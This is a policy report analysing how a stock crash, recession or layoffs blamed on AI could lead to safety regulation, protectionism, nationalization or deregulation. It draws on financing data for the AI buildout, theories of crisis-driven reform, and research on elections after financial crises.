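# How an economic shock blamed on AI could reshape the politics of AI regulation

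## What an AI-blamed shock is and the four outcomes it could bring

An AI-blamed shock is a sharp economic loss that much of the public or the political class blames on artificial intelligence (AI), whether or not AI caused it. The loss could be a stock market crash, a recession or a wave of layoffs. Such a shock matters for AI governance because a crisis can give lawmakers a reason and an opportunity to change rules they would otherwise leave alone. AI governance means the laws, standards and institutions that steer how companies build and use AI.

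A great deal of money now depends on AI paying off. Hyperscalers, the few very large companies that build and run data centers around the world, expected to spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Investors have already had one scare. Companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November 2026, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026).

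### Three kinds of shock

An investment bust is a collapse in the value and funding of AI companies and data centers after investors have put in more than the returns can justify. Investors lower their estimate of what AI will earn, and the largest cloud companies cut their spending. The chip makers, builders and smaller cloud companies that depended on that spending then lose revenue, lay off staff and in some cases default. Shareholders lose money first, and in the United States they include many people of modest means. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* cites a survey in which about 54 percent of people with incomes between $30,000 and $80,000 had investment accounts. Electricity customers could also lose money if utilities ask regulators to let them charge all customers for power lines and plants built for data centers.

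Firms can overbuild in this way even when each acts sensibly. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, models the boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. In such a contest, each firm has reason to invest more than the return to society justifies.

Job losses from automation, by contrast, occur when the technology works. Firms use AI for tasks that people did, hire fewer juniors and then cut jobs. The displaced workers spend less, so businesses with no link to AI lose customers. Workers in the exposed occupations bear most of the loss, while the owners of AI companies may gain. In a simulation of this chain in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, growth first rises and later falls below its historical trend, because "every displaced worker is also a lost consumer".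 The report found that displacement had not yet occurred at scale as of June 2026.

AI systems could also cause a disruption directly. Trading programs that respond to the same signal could all sell at once, with each fall in price setting off more sales. Or attackers could use an AI model to break into a bank or payment network, stopping payments and frightening depositors into pulling out their money. Depositors and people waiting to be paid would be hurt within hours, and most of them would have no money in AI. Researchers have studied this scenario much less than the other two, though the BIS observes that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster. Tests and incident reports for AI models are best suited to preventing this scenario, and have little bearing on problems such as overpriced data centers.

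### From a sectoral bust to an economy-wide crash

Ramzanali separates a sectoral bubble burst, in which the AI industry suffers most of the harm, from an economy-wide crash, in which losses reach lenders, lenders cut credit to unrelated businesses, and those businesses then cut jobs. The dot-com bust of 2000 is the usual model for the milder case, but even then Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs, the Nasdaq index fell by 80 percent, and the American economy entered a recession in March 2001. In the economy-wide crash of 2008, nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs and 10 million lost their homes.

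A recession can occur without a systemic financial crisis, in which much of a country's banking system fails or needs rescue. The United States had such a crisis in 2008 but not in the 2001 recession. According to the BIS, the canal, railway, 1920s and dot-com booms all ended in economy-wide recessions, so an AI recession would have several precedents. Whether banks would also fail depends on who holds the losses, which debt, private credit and cross-ownership help determine.

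A company that builds out of its own profits can survive losing the money, but one that borrows passes part of the loss to its lenders. Jason Furman reports in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026) that new borrowing paid for about 9 percent of the five biggest AI spenders' capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. Much of the borrowing is also hard to see. *Building AI on credit* (Eren 2026) describes a rising share of spending that runs through long-term debt and complex arrangements off the companies' balance sheets. In a typical arrangement described in the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a separate legal entity owns the data center and borrows to build it. The hyperscaler holds a minority stake, signs a long lease whose rent pays the lenders, and may guarantee part of the debt.

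Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana follows this pattern. Meta owns 20 percent of the venture, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own the rest. The vehicle borrowed roughly $27 billion, around 90 percent of the project's value, and has about $1.12 of cash coming in for every $1 it owes, according to estimates that Schmedders cites. Meta can leave when the leases come up for renewal every four years, but it must then make up the difference if the site sells below an agreed price. When the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for Hyperion's debt and for the debt of a second Meta site in Texas with different owners. An investor who held both debts was, in effect, relying on Meta for repayment of each.

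Private credit is lending by specialized funds instead of banks, on terms that lender and borrower negotiate directly. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) counted over $200 billion of such loans to AI-related firms, almost 8 percent of all private credit. The money comes largely from the public, through pensions, life insurance and retirement accounts, and banks lend to the funds as well. These lenders could also lose money if generative AI works well enough to take customers from the software firms they lend to. *AI disruption in private credit* (2026) reports that business development companies, a type of fund that makes many private credit loans, have lent around $115 billion to software firms. The BIS bulletin found no damage to these loans so far.

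AI companies also own shares in one another. For example, a chip maker buys shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money on chips. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, traced the deals of 1,246 AI firms from 2021 to 2025 and found that 55.2 percent of the investment in AI firms, by value, came from other AI firms. Deals in which the investor and target also had a supplier-customer relationship made up 46.4 percent of AI-to-AI deal value. A good part of the industry's funding does come from AI firms, but both shares are probably too high, because the data do not show how much each investor put into a deal, and a funding round with one AI investor among several is counted at its full value.

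Furman thinks a repeat of 2008 is unlikely. In 2008, the firms that held risky mortgage securities had leverage of 30 to 40 times or more and funded long loans with overnight borrowing, whereas business development companies today have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of equity. Lenders are also demanding higher returns for the risk. Bonds of CoreWeave, a company that borrows to buy chips and rents them out, yield about 15 percent. Ryan Cummings of Stanford also contrasts an AI bust with 2008 in Hendrix (2025), *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*. Most Americans' wealth is in their homes, and in 2008 falling house prices hurt both households and banks' balance sheets. Cummings still expects that a large and lasting fall in AI shares would cause a recession.

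Aldasoro and colleagues likewise judged the risks moderate in January 2026, partly because spending on data centers and chip plants was only about 1 percent of American output, half the size of the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. That figure is from mid-2025, and spending has grown a lot since. Furman's argument for calm is stronger because it rests on how much the holders of the debt have themselves borrowed, which determines whether losses spread beyond them. Its weakness is that the financing is opaque and may include guarantees that investors haven't priced because they don't know about them. Furman concedes that a serious hidden problem, if there is one, would most likely be in the financing. For now, it looks realistic that an AI bust would cause a recession, but less likely that it would cause a systemic financial crisis.

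### Cause and blame

Politicians respond to what people believe caused a loss, even if the belief is wrong. Blame attribution is the process by which people and politicians settle on who or what is responsible, and layoffs in the United States show how easily they can get this wrong. Employers cited AI in more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025 and tariffs in fewer than 8,000. HCAMag's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* quotes economists who find that split hard to believe. Companies have a reason to credit AI, since it makes them look modern, whereas admitting to weak sales or past overhiring makes them look badly run. The consultancy Oxford Economics, in a briefing that NewsNation reported, called blaming AI for layoffs largely an investor-relations move. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer that some firms blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway (Fortune, 2026).

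The employment figures support the skeptics. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compares occupations by their exposure to AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. If AI were causing most of the rise, unemployment should have risen more among the most exposed workers.

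Some claims that AI caused layoffs are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* describes a survey in which 60 percent of executives said they had cut staff in anticipation of gains from AI, and only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI already in use. Technology companies may also be cutting staff to pay for data centers, as one labor economist told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

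AI can also cause harm without being blamed for it. The most likely current example is jobs that employers never advertise. Human resources executives say that AI is reducing hiring more than it is causing dismissals, according to SIEPR, and a study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a marked decline in employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations such as software development. With extra controls, the decline becomes notable only from 2024, when AI was good enough to be a plausible cause. Economists still dispute how much of the decline AI caused, since higher interest rates and remote work also hurt young applicants. But rejected applicants aren't told whether AI played a part, and may well blame the economy, the government or a poor choice of degree.

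### Four outcomes, and how to recognize them in law

Governments could answer an AI-blamed shock with safety-oriented regulation, protectionism, nationalization or a deregulatory backlash. The operative text of a law is a more reliable guide to which of these has happened than speeches are, because a politician can call almost any measure a safety measure.

| Outcome | What the law does | A sign for it | A sign against it |
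|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-oriented regulation | Sets rules meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as testing, licensing, audits, incident reports or limits on development | Developers must test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and a regulator can block a release | The duties concern only lending, accounting or the sale of shares |
| Protectionism | Shields domestic firms or workers from competition, through trade barriers or limits on replacing workers with machines | A tariff on foreign AI services, or a minimum number of human staff however well the machine performs | Foreign and domestic systems face the same test, and any system that passes may do the work |
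| Nationalization | Gives the state full or controlling ownership of a company or its assets | A public body receives a majority of the voting shares, or the data centers themselves | The state takes only a minority holding, called a government stake |
| Deregulatory backlash | Loosens rules after a shock, to revive the industry or to undo a crackdown | A new act repeals or suspends an existing duty on AI developers in the name of recovery | The duty lapses on a date that lawmakers fixed before the shock |

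Safety and protection will often be hard to tell apart. Suppose a law requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis an AI system makes. The requirement looks like a safety rule if it ends once the system proves as accurate as doctors, but it protects doctors' jobs if it stays in force whatever the evidence.

The table omits two likely responses. One is a law limiting what private credit funds may lend to data centers. It would be new and perhaps strict regulation after an AI crash, but it would do nothing to make AI models safer. The other is a bailout, which uses public money, guarantees or special legal treatment to keep a failing private firm or its creditors from bearing their losses. Lawmakers can attach almost any other provision to a bailout. For example, they could lend to a failing AI developer on condition that outside auditors test its models, which would put a rescue and a safety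 rule in one statute. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI firms but argues that any relief should bring the public something in return, such as an equity stake.

The outcomes can also follow one another. A legislature might impose licensing in the year after a crash and repeal it five years later, when memories have faded and the industry promises growth. This pattern, in which rules loosen in a boom, tighten after a bust and loosen again, is called a regulatory cycle. A researcher who looked at that country after two years would conclude that the shock had strengthened safety rules, and would miss any later repeal.

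### The inference from past crises

People who hope a crash would lead to safer AI reason that governments have tightened rules after past crises and would do the same for AI. This analogy may fail in two places.

The type of shock matters because lessons from systemic financial crises, when banks fail and governments must act within days, may not apply to a fall in share prices without bank failures. They may apply even less to automation, which could eliminate jobs over several years without any one week feeling like an emergency.

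The other is the target of blame. After an investment bust, the public could blame AI developers, but also lenders, the central bank, the president or foreign competitors, and each of these suggests a different law. Even anger at developers might not build support for a law on testing models for dangerous abilities. People whose pensions shrank because data centers stood empty would be angry that AI had earned too little, and such a law would not address that complaint.

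## Theories of why crises change policy

### Policy windows

After a crash, many people would want the government to act, but few of them would have a particular law in mind. The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how the American government chooses what to work on, concluded that a large change happens only when officials see a condition as a problem, a worked-out proposal already exists, and the political mood favors action, all at the same time. Such a change can pass during a policy window, a short period when a problem has enough attention. People Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs promote a proposal for years and then, when a window opens, present it as the solution to whatever problem has come up.

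The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do in the crisis depends on the ideas "lying around".

After a crisis, a proposal can become law because it is ready, even if it fits the problem badly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals and a steep fall in US share prices, required independent audit committees, restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, and made companies certify their internal controls. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano writes in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that policy entrepreneurs had promoted these measures for some time, and that research gave little support to the idea that they prevented audit failures.

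On this theory, a shock blamed on AI could produce any of the four outcomes, depending on which one has a finished bill and a determined sponsor. After a crash unrelated to dangerous AI abilities, legislatures could pass a law on testing frontier models or a union's bill on minimum staffing. If legislatures regularly responded to crashes with major laws nobody had proposed beforehand, the theory would be wrong about the need for ready-made proposals. The idea of a window is harder to test, because observers often infer that one was open because a law passed.

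### The war of attrition

Governments sometimes leave a problem alone for years even though everyone agrees it needs fixing and the damage keeps growing. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explain this with the war of attrition, a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up. In their version, a government can end its deficit only by raising taxes, and one of two groups will have to pay more than half of the increase. Until one group agrees to do so, the government pays some of its bills through inflation and other harmful taxes, which hurt both groups. Each group knows how badly it is suffering but can only guess how badly the other is, so each holds out, hoping the other will give in first.

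France in the 1920s is their main historical case. In the fall of 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 percent across the board. Conservatives preferred indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, while Socialists wanted a levy on capital, and both voted the plan down. Inflation rose sharply and investors moved money abroad during the eighteen months of inaction that followed. A lasting settlement came only in 1926, after the right had consolidated its power. It closely resembled a program from 1924, and its burden fell mainly on the working class.

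A group gives in when the cost of waiting a little longer equals what it can expect to gain by waiting:

h × (2α − 1) / r = γ × (θ + ½ − α)

Here h is the chance per year that the rival gives in, if it has not already done so. α is the loser's share of the new taxes, which is more than one half, and r is the interest rate. γ is the fraction of its spending, including interest, that the government covers with harmful taxes before a settlement. θ is the extra damage that each dollar of those taxes does to the group. Both sides of the equation are multiples of the yearly tax bill that would end the deficit.

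Suppose, for illustration, that this bill is $100 billion a year, of which the loser pays $75 billion and the winner $25 billion. A group then pays $50 billion a year less if its rival gives in than if it gives in itself. At an interest rate of 5 percent, saving that amount every year forever is worth $1 trillion today.

With γ at one half and θ at 1.25, waiting one more year means $50 billion in harmful taxes. The group pays half of them, $25 billion, and suffers another $62.5 billion in damage, for a total of $87.5 billion, which is $12.5 billion more than it would pay if it gave in. The government's debt also grows, which adds $37.5 billion to the present value of what the group would pay if it gave in later. Waiting therefore costs the group $50 billion, or 5 percent of the possible gain, so it holds out as long as it sees more than a 5 percent chance that its rival will give in that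 year. Each year the rival holds out is evidence that it can bear a lot, so the group lowers its estimate of that chance and gives in when the estimate reaches 5 percent.

| Illustrative case | Gain if the rival gives in | Cost of waiting a year | Group gives in when the rival's yearly chance of doing so falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser pays 75 percent | $1,000 billion | $50 billion | 5 percent |
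| Loser pays 60 percent | $400 billion | $57.5 billion | about 14 percent |
| Loser pays 75 percent, and θ rises to 2.25 | $1,000 billion | $100 billion | 10 percent |

A fairer split and greater pain both bring a settlement sooner. A crisis can produce reform by increasing the pain, and Alesina and Drazen think that accelerating inflation ended the French and German standoffs of the 1920s in this way. In the 1930s France again had large deficits but no high inflation, and it had not resolved them when the Second World War began. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) later tested the model on a large sample of countries and found that governments were more likely to stabilize their budgets during crises, early in a new government's term, and where a single party held a large majority. These results fit the model, although strong new governments might act faster even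 without a war of attrition.

For AI, the model predicts a delay and then a settlement on terms that the losing side had earlier refused. It best fits the fight over who pays for unused data centers and the power lines built for them. Shareholders, lenders, electricity customers and taxpayers would each have reason to hold out, and a bailout would mean taxpayers had lost. Quick settlements would count against the model if the burden was very uneven and nobody knew how much the others could bear. Long delays would also count against it if the parties would share the burden equally.

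Safety-oriented regulation fits the model poorly. Balancing the budget stops the inflation that was hurting both groups, but safety tests would not undo the losses from an investment bust, so a deeper crash would not make it more painful to go without them. The model fits better if attackers use AI to shut down payment systems, because the damage could recur until governments made the AI models or the payment systems safer.

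### Do crises cause reform?

In *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms*, Drazen and Grilli (1990) extended this reasoning to show that an economic crisis can leave a country better off. In their model, very high inflation gives competing groups a reason to settle their conflict, while policies that reduce the harm from inflation, such as tying wages to prices, delay reform. If the same holds for a shock blamed on AI, generous relief for laid-off workers would weaken the pressure for deeper changes.

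The economist Dani Rodrik objected that the link between crisis and reform is true almost by definition, because reform becomes an issue only when existing policy is failing, and a crisis is an extreme failure. If a country in crisis has not reformed, defenders of the theory can always say that the crisis is not yet bad enough. Rodrik asked why South Korea's politicians changed course at the first sign of trouble, while Brazil's let the country come close to hyperinflation several times before acting. The war of attrition model offers a partial explanation, since groups that expect to share the burden fairly have less reason to hold out.

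Researchers can test the hypothesis by comparing reform after crises with reform at other times. Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues did this in *Policies in Hard Times* (2021) and found that reform slowed after crises. But they defined reform as the opening of markets such as trade and finance, so their result is evidence against the idea that crises open markets, and we can infer little from it about whether crises bring new safety rules. The type of crisis may matter too. *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* (2011), a Credit Writedowns column on research by Campos, Hsiao and Nugent, proposes that political crises lead to reform more than economic ones do. If that is right, a modest AI bust that brought down a government could change policy more than a larger one that did not.

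Rodrik also explained how a crisis can help pass reforms that have little to do with it. Latin American governments in the 1980s and 1990s combined the budget measures needed to end inflation with lower tariffs and the sale of state companies. Interest groups that disliked the tariff cuts and sales accepted the package because they badly needed inflation to end. In Rodrik's illustration, removing a 50 percent tariff moves about five pesos between groups for every peso the economy gains. If the same package also ends an inflation crisis and raises everyone's income by 10 percent, less than one peso moves between groups for every peso gained.

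A bailout with safety conditions attached would work this way, and it seems the most plausible way for an investment bust to lead to safety rules. A government could use the same method to attach limits on replacing workers or to suspend developers' existing duties, so the method does not favor safety over the other outcomes.

### The ratchet

In Latin America, crises led governments to reduce their role in the economy. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the wars and depressions of the twentieth century had the opposite effect, leaving governments permanently larger. *Ratchet effect* (Coyne, Hall and Owens, 2025) describes this pattern, in which government does more, and in more areas, during a crisis and then shrinks afterwards, but not to its earlier size.

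In an essay for the online library Econlib, Higgs reports that British government spending rose from 12.7 percent of national output in 1913 to 26.2 percent in 1920, two years after the First World War ended. New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War. Such measures survive partly because emergency laws and court rulings stay in force until somebody removes them, and partly because the public gets used to a more active government. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009), Higgs also stresses the role of opportunists, inside and outside government, who use an emergency to pursue their own objectives. They are much the same people as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, though Higgs dislikes the results of their work.

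The ratchet theory predicts that some emergency controls will outlast a crisis, but it does not predict which measures a government will choose. If a government licensed AI developers or nationalized a failing one during a crash, the theory implies that some of that control would remain ten years later. A deregulatory backlash that left fewer rules than before the crash would count against the theory.

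One test of Higgs's idea, *Crises and government* (2018), found that government was larger five years after a currency crisis and larger still after ten. This supports the claim that crises have lasting effects, but the ratchet also involves a partial retreat after the crisis, and the growth between the fifth and tenth years does not seem to fit that pattern. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs responds to statistical work in general by arguing that the most important legacies of crises are institutional and ideological, and that no statistician could extract them from a time series. He may be right, but this makes the theory hard to refute.

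Differences in whom people blamed probably explain the contrast with Latin America. During the Depression many Americans lost faith in markets and wanted the government to step in, whereas runaway inflation is easy to blame on a government that prints money. An AI crash could produce either reaction, because people might blame reckless companies or they might blame officials who had promoted data centers and let utilities build for them.

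### Quiet and noisy politics

Companies may get the rules they want even when the public blames them. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained when this happens in a 2011 book on corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about takeovers, and the managers of large companies usually prevailed. Legislators deferred to their expertise, and managers often helped to write the rules in informal working groups. Culpepper called this quiet politics. When voters follow an issue closely, politics becomes noisy, and politicians who side with business risk losing votes. Voters followed executive pay closely, and managers had a harder time controlling that issue.

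In ordinary times, AI regulation has the features of quiet politics. Developers know far more about their models than legislators do, and few voters have views on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. A crash would draw public attention to AI policy and weaken the developers' influence over it. But voters could well demand protection for jobs, and once a law had passed, agencies would work out the technical details after the public had stopped paying attention.

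Culpepper's account would look doubtful if AI companies won a major loosening of rules against the wishes of voters who were paying close attention, or if they regularly lost on obscure technical questions. A loosening that voters supported would be consistent with it. In a recession, many people might accept weaker rules if they thought this would bring back jobs, and the issue's prominence would then help the industry. Experiments on bank scandals, discussed later in this report, test how voters respond when such an issue becomes prominent.

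### Coffee and Romano on laws written after a crash

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, describes what happens as an issue goes from noisy back to quiet. Investors are what the economist Mancur Olson called a latent group, meaning many people who share an interest but are scattered and badly organized. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) argues that a crisis encourages political entrepreneurs to take on the work of organizing such a group, and a reform passes. As the crisis recedes, the financial industry regains its usual advantage. Regulators implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and eventually legislators cut it back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". In March 2012, less than two years after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the 2008 crisis, Coffee judged that its executive pay rules were already much looser.

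Coffee thinks rules against systemic risk, the danger that failures spread through the whole financial system, are especially vulnerable politically. Even pension funds and unions, which normally speak for investors, may side with the banks, because limiting this risk could reduce lending and employment. Rules against severe harm from AI could face the same problem. The people these rules protect may never know they were in danger, while workers and shareholders would notice slower growth in the industry.

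Coffee's theory therefore predicts safety-oriented regulation followed by a deregulatory backlash, at least if the public blames the developers. The theory would be wrong if regulators typically enforced crisis laws as strictly ten years later as they did at first. The next sections address this question with statistical tests of the regulatory cycle.

Romano argues nearly the opposite, that bad crisis laws last too long. Legislators who want to be reelected must act before anyone knows what caused the crisis, so they adopt proposals that already exist. The American system then makes the resulting laws hard to change. Congress took decades to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act's separation of commercial and investment banking, and eight years to exempt even the smallest firms from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's audit requirements. The Dodd-Frank Act ran to 848 pages, compared with 37 for Glass-Steagall,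 and required regulators to write 400 rules. Romano proposes sunset clauses, which force Congress to review a law after a set period. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) describes Romano's proposal to have a panel of independent experts carry out the review.

Coffee accepts that crisis laws often contain flaws but answers that the industry usually gets them removed soon enough. He argues that scattered investors can win only during a crisis, so waiting for calm would in practice mean no reform. He also objects that the industry could capture the review held when a law is due to expire. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues on other grounds that laws with expiry dates lack the benefits claimed for them and harm the political process.

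Both scholars could be right about Dodd-Frank, because a law can remain in place while its enforcement weakens. Regulators had missed 104 of the law's deadlines by its first anniversary. Romano thought this showed that Congress had given them an absurd workload, but it also fits Coffee's prediction of half-hearted implementation.

Romano's later paper, *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024), complicates Coffee's account in two ways. First, an industry may not want to weaken a law. Romano notes that large banks that have already paid to comply benefit when the cost keeps out smaller rivals. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, said that regulation in some cases "acts as a bit of a moat around our business". The largest AI developers might defend a licensing system for the same reason. Second, reform is possible in calm times. Of the 25 important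 banking statutes Romano examined, 15 passed neither during a banking crisis nor in the two years after one. The crisis laws did contain more regulation, though, and Romano adds that more regulation is not necessarily bad policy.

For AI safety, Coffee's argument for using a crisis to pass laws seems stronger than the case for waiting, because the people safety rules protect are even less organized than investors. Romano's warning about haste still applies to what goes into the law. Legislators could avoid that haste by drafting the law before the crash. But if they then presented a law on dangerous AI abilities as a remedy for overbuilt data centers, they would give its opponents an easy argument for repeal.

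### The conditions that decide the outcome

Together, the theories imply that the outcome depends on who is blamed, who governs, which proposals are ready and how long attention lasts. Safety-oriented regulation is most likely if the public blames developers for recklessness, the government wants to act and has the votes, and a testing bill already exists. If people instead blame foreign competitors or the replacement of workers, the same government has more reason to choose protectionism. If they blame regulators for holding the industry back, looser regulation becomes more likely.

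Who governs affects whether a law passes and how much it changes. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* finds that American banking laws passed in response to crises tend to come from Congresses with more liberal members and to follow heavier media attention to banking. A crash under a government hostile to regulation could therefore produce little new regulation until the next election, and by then voters may care about something else.

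Public attention also has to last after the law passes. A law that leaves the details to an agency takes effect only as the agency writes its rules, and by then AI developers may be the only ones still following the subject. Advocates can reduce this risk by putting the main duties in the statute, but that would lock in technical requirements for a technology that changes within months.

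## Elections and parliaments after financial crises

A government needs enough votes in parliament to answer a crash with a new law, and after past financial crises governments usually had fewer votes than before. In *Going to extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) studied more than 800 general elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. They found that far-right parties gained after banking crises, while government majorities shrank. Ordinary recessions had much weaker effects, so the political effects of an AI crash would depend heavily on whether it caused a banking crisis or an ordinary recession.

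### What counts as a crisis and as an extreme party

The detailed figures come from the study's 2015 working paper, which covers only elections to the lower house of parliament. Most of the countries in its sample are in Western Europe, and the others are the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The paper defines a systemic financial crisis as an episode of bank runs, or of sharply rising defaults and heavy losses of capital, that ends in public intervention, bankruptcy or forced mergers. It avoids broader definitions that also count stock market crashes, currency crashes, bursts of inflation and government defaults.

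The study covers 103 crises, but banking crises spread across borders, so the number of independent cases is far smaller. The postwar results rest largely on two waves, because 15 of the 29 crises since 1950 began in 2007 or 2008 and another 10 began between 1987 and 1992.

For the interwar years, the paper mostly follows an existing list of parties that wanted to replace the system of government. For later years, it uses party platforms and country studies to classify parties with more than 0.1 percent of the vote. Its postwar far right includes neo-Nazi parties and populist ones such as the UK Independence Party and the Swiss People's Party, and the populists made most of the far right's gains. The far left consists of communist and other anti-capitalist parties. Some classifications are debatable, such as counting Italy's anti-establishment Five Star Movement and the Green Party of England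 and Wales as far left.

The study found no electorally successful party of either kind in the United States. American voters who move toward an extreme usually do so within one of the two big parties, where this method cannot detect the shift. This is a serious gap because most leading AI companies are American.

### Votes, majorities and protest

Far-right parties won about 6 percent of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after. The far left made no significant gain.

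These averages could simply reflect the recessions that usually accompany banking crises. To separate the two, Funke and colleagues started from each peak in output per person and estimated how politics had changed one to five years later:

change since the peak = country effect + θF × F + θN × N + controls

F equals 1 if a financial crisis broke out within two years of the peak, and N equals 1 if the economy shrank without one. θF and θN are the average political changes after peaks with and without a crisis, respectively, compared with years that were not peaks. The controls are economic growth and inflation.

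On this measure, the reported rise in far-right votes is about 30 percent within five years of a crisis. The rise is relative to the parties' starting share, so far-right parties that start with 10 percent of the vote would reach 13 percent. The exact estimate for the fifth year is 32.8 log points, or a rise of 39 percent, which would take them to 13.9 percent. Parties that started at 2 percent would still be below 3 percent.

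Individual cases vary widely around this average. Norway's Progress Party went from 3.7 percent of the vote in 1985 to 13 percent in 1989, after the country's banking crisis. In Sweden, right-wing parties of this kind won less than 1 percent in 1988 and 6.8 percent in 1991. The average result holds without both the Great Depression and the crisis of 2007–08, and with controls for turnout, the voting system and whether the government is presidential or parliamentary.

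Since 1950, the governing parties' share of the vote has been 4.4 percentage points lower in the five years after a financial crisis than at other times, down from an average of about 50 percent. A loss of that size can easily end a government's majority. Sweden's center-right alliance governed with a majority after the 2006 election and without one after 2010. Parliaments also gained about one party on average after these crises. These changes do not appear in the data from before the Second World War.

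Street protest also increased. Across the 20 countries, the average number of general strikes, violent riots and anti-government demonstrations rose from about 1.2 per year before a crisis to just under 3 per year after it. Demonstrations almost tripled, and general strikes rose by at least a third.

The effects peak and fade at different times. Support for the government falls furthest in the second year and is no longer clearly below its starting point by the fifth. The far-right vote grows until about the fifth year, and after the eighth it is no longer statistically distinguishable from its level before the crisis. Protest is strongest in the fourth and fifth years, the last for which there are estimates. The increase in the number of parties lasts longest, about a decade in the working paper. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015), a column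 summarizing the work, describes this increase as the only persistent change.

### Crises compared with recessions

The study also compared financial crises with a stricter benchmark, "non-financial macro disasters". These are recessions without a banking crisis in which output per person fell faster than it does in the average financial crisis recession.

| Outcome | After a financial crisis | After an ordinary recession | After a deep recession without a financial crisis |
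|---|---|---|---|
| Far-right vote, year 5, 1919–2014 | +32.8 | +7.5 | +11.6 (unclear) |
| Far-right vote, year 5, since 1950 | +35.6 | +8.6 (unclear) | +28.9 (unclear) |
| Government vote, year 2, since 1950 | −9.1 | −0.5 (unclear) | +0.3 (unclear) |
| Number of parties, year 5, since 1950 | +9.8 | +2.4 (unclear) | +12.6 (unclear) |
| Street protest, year 4, since 1950 | +28.8 | −0.3 (unclear) | +4.4 (unclear) |

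The protest figures are percentage deviations from trend. The rest are logarithmic changes, which are close to percentage changes when small. "Unclear" means the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, even by a lenient standard.

In the postwar period, the far-right vote had risen about four times as much by the fifth year after a financial crisis as after an ordinary recession, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the interwar years, though, far-right parties also gained substantially after ordinary recessions, and the study cannot show that they gained more after crises.

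The contrast between financial crises and deep recessions is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Financial crises do stand out against equally severe downturns in their effect on far-right votes in the first two years. By the fifth year, however, the postwar estimates are 35.6 for financial crises and 28.9 for deep recessions, and the recession estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be anywhere from zero to far larger than that of a crisis.

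Finland shows how much the classification of crises matters. The authors cite the True Finns, a populist party whose vote share rose from 4.1 percent in 2007 to 19.1 percent in 2011, as an example of what happens after a financial crisis. But in their own list they classify Finland's downturn from 2008 as a deep recession without a banking crisis, so the party made these gains without one.

Funke and colleagues offer three possible reasons why financial crises differ from other downturns, but leave testing them to later work. Voters may see a recession caused by an oil shock or a war as excusable, but a banking crisis as the result of policy failure and favoritism. Governments usually bail out banks in a crisis, which is very unpopular. Crises may also increase inequality, or conflict between creditors and debtors, more than other downturns do.

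### Where an AI share crash belongs

The dot-com bust is the obvious test because share prices collapsed without a wave of bank failures. Funke and colleagues classify the American downturn that followed the 2000 peak as an ordinary recession, along with the downturns that began in 2001 in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland. None of the five was severe enough for their list of deep recessions. By the same rule, a recession that followed an AI share crash without bank failures would count as ordinary, or as deep if output fell far enough.

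The expected political effect would then be small. Under the estimate for the whole period since 1919, far-right parties with 10 percent of the vote would rise to about 10.8 percent after five years, and the government would not clearly lose support.

*Resolving Debt Overhang* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) looks at American stock market crashes, including the one in 2000–02, separately from banking crises. Congress appeared more polarized after stock market crashes, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and such comparisons cover only 10 to 15 Congresses. Surveys in which Americans placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative showed a negligible increase at the extremes.

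There are still reasons to expect more anger after an AI crash than after the dot-com bust. The three explanations for why financial crises are different are blame, bailouts and disputes over debt, and an AI bust could involve all three without any bank being in trouble. The study's definition also covers only banks, so a collapse of private credit funds that hurt pensions and life insurers would not count as a crisis, even if it felt like one to the people who lost money.

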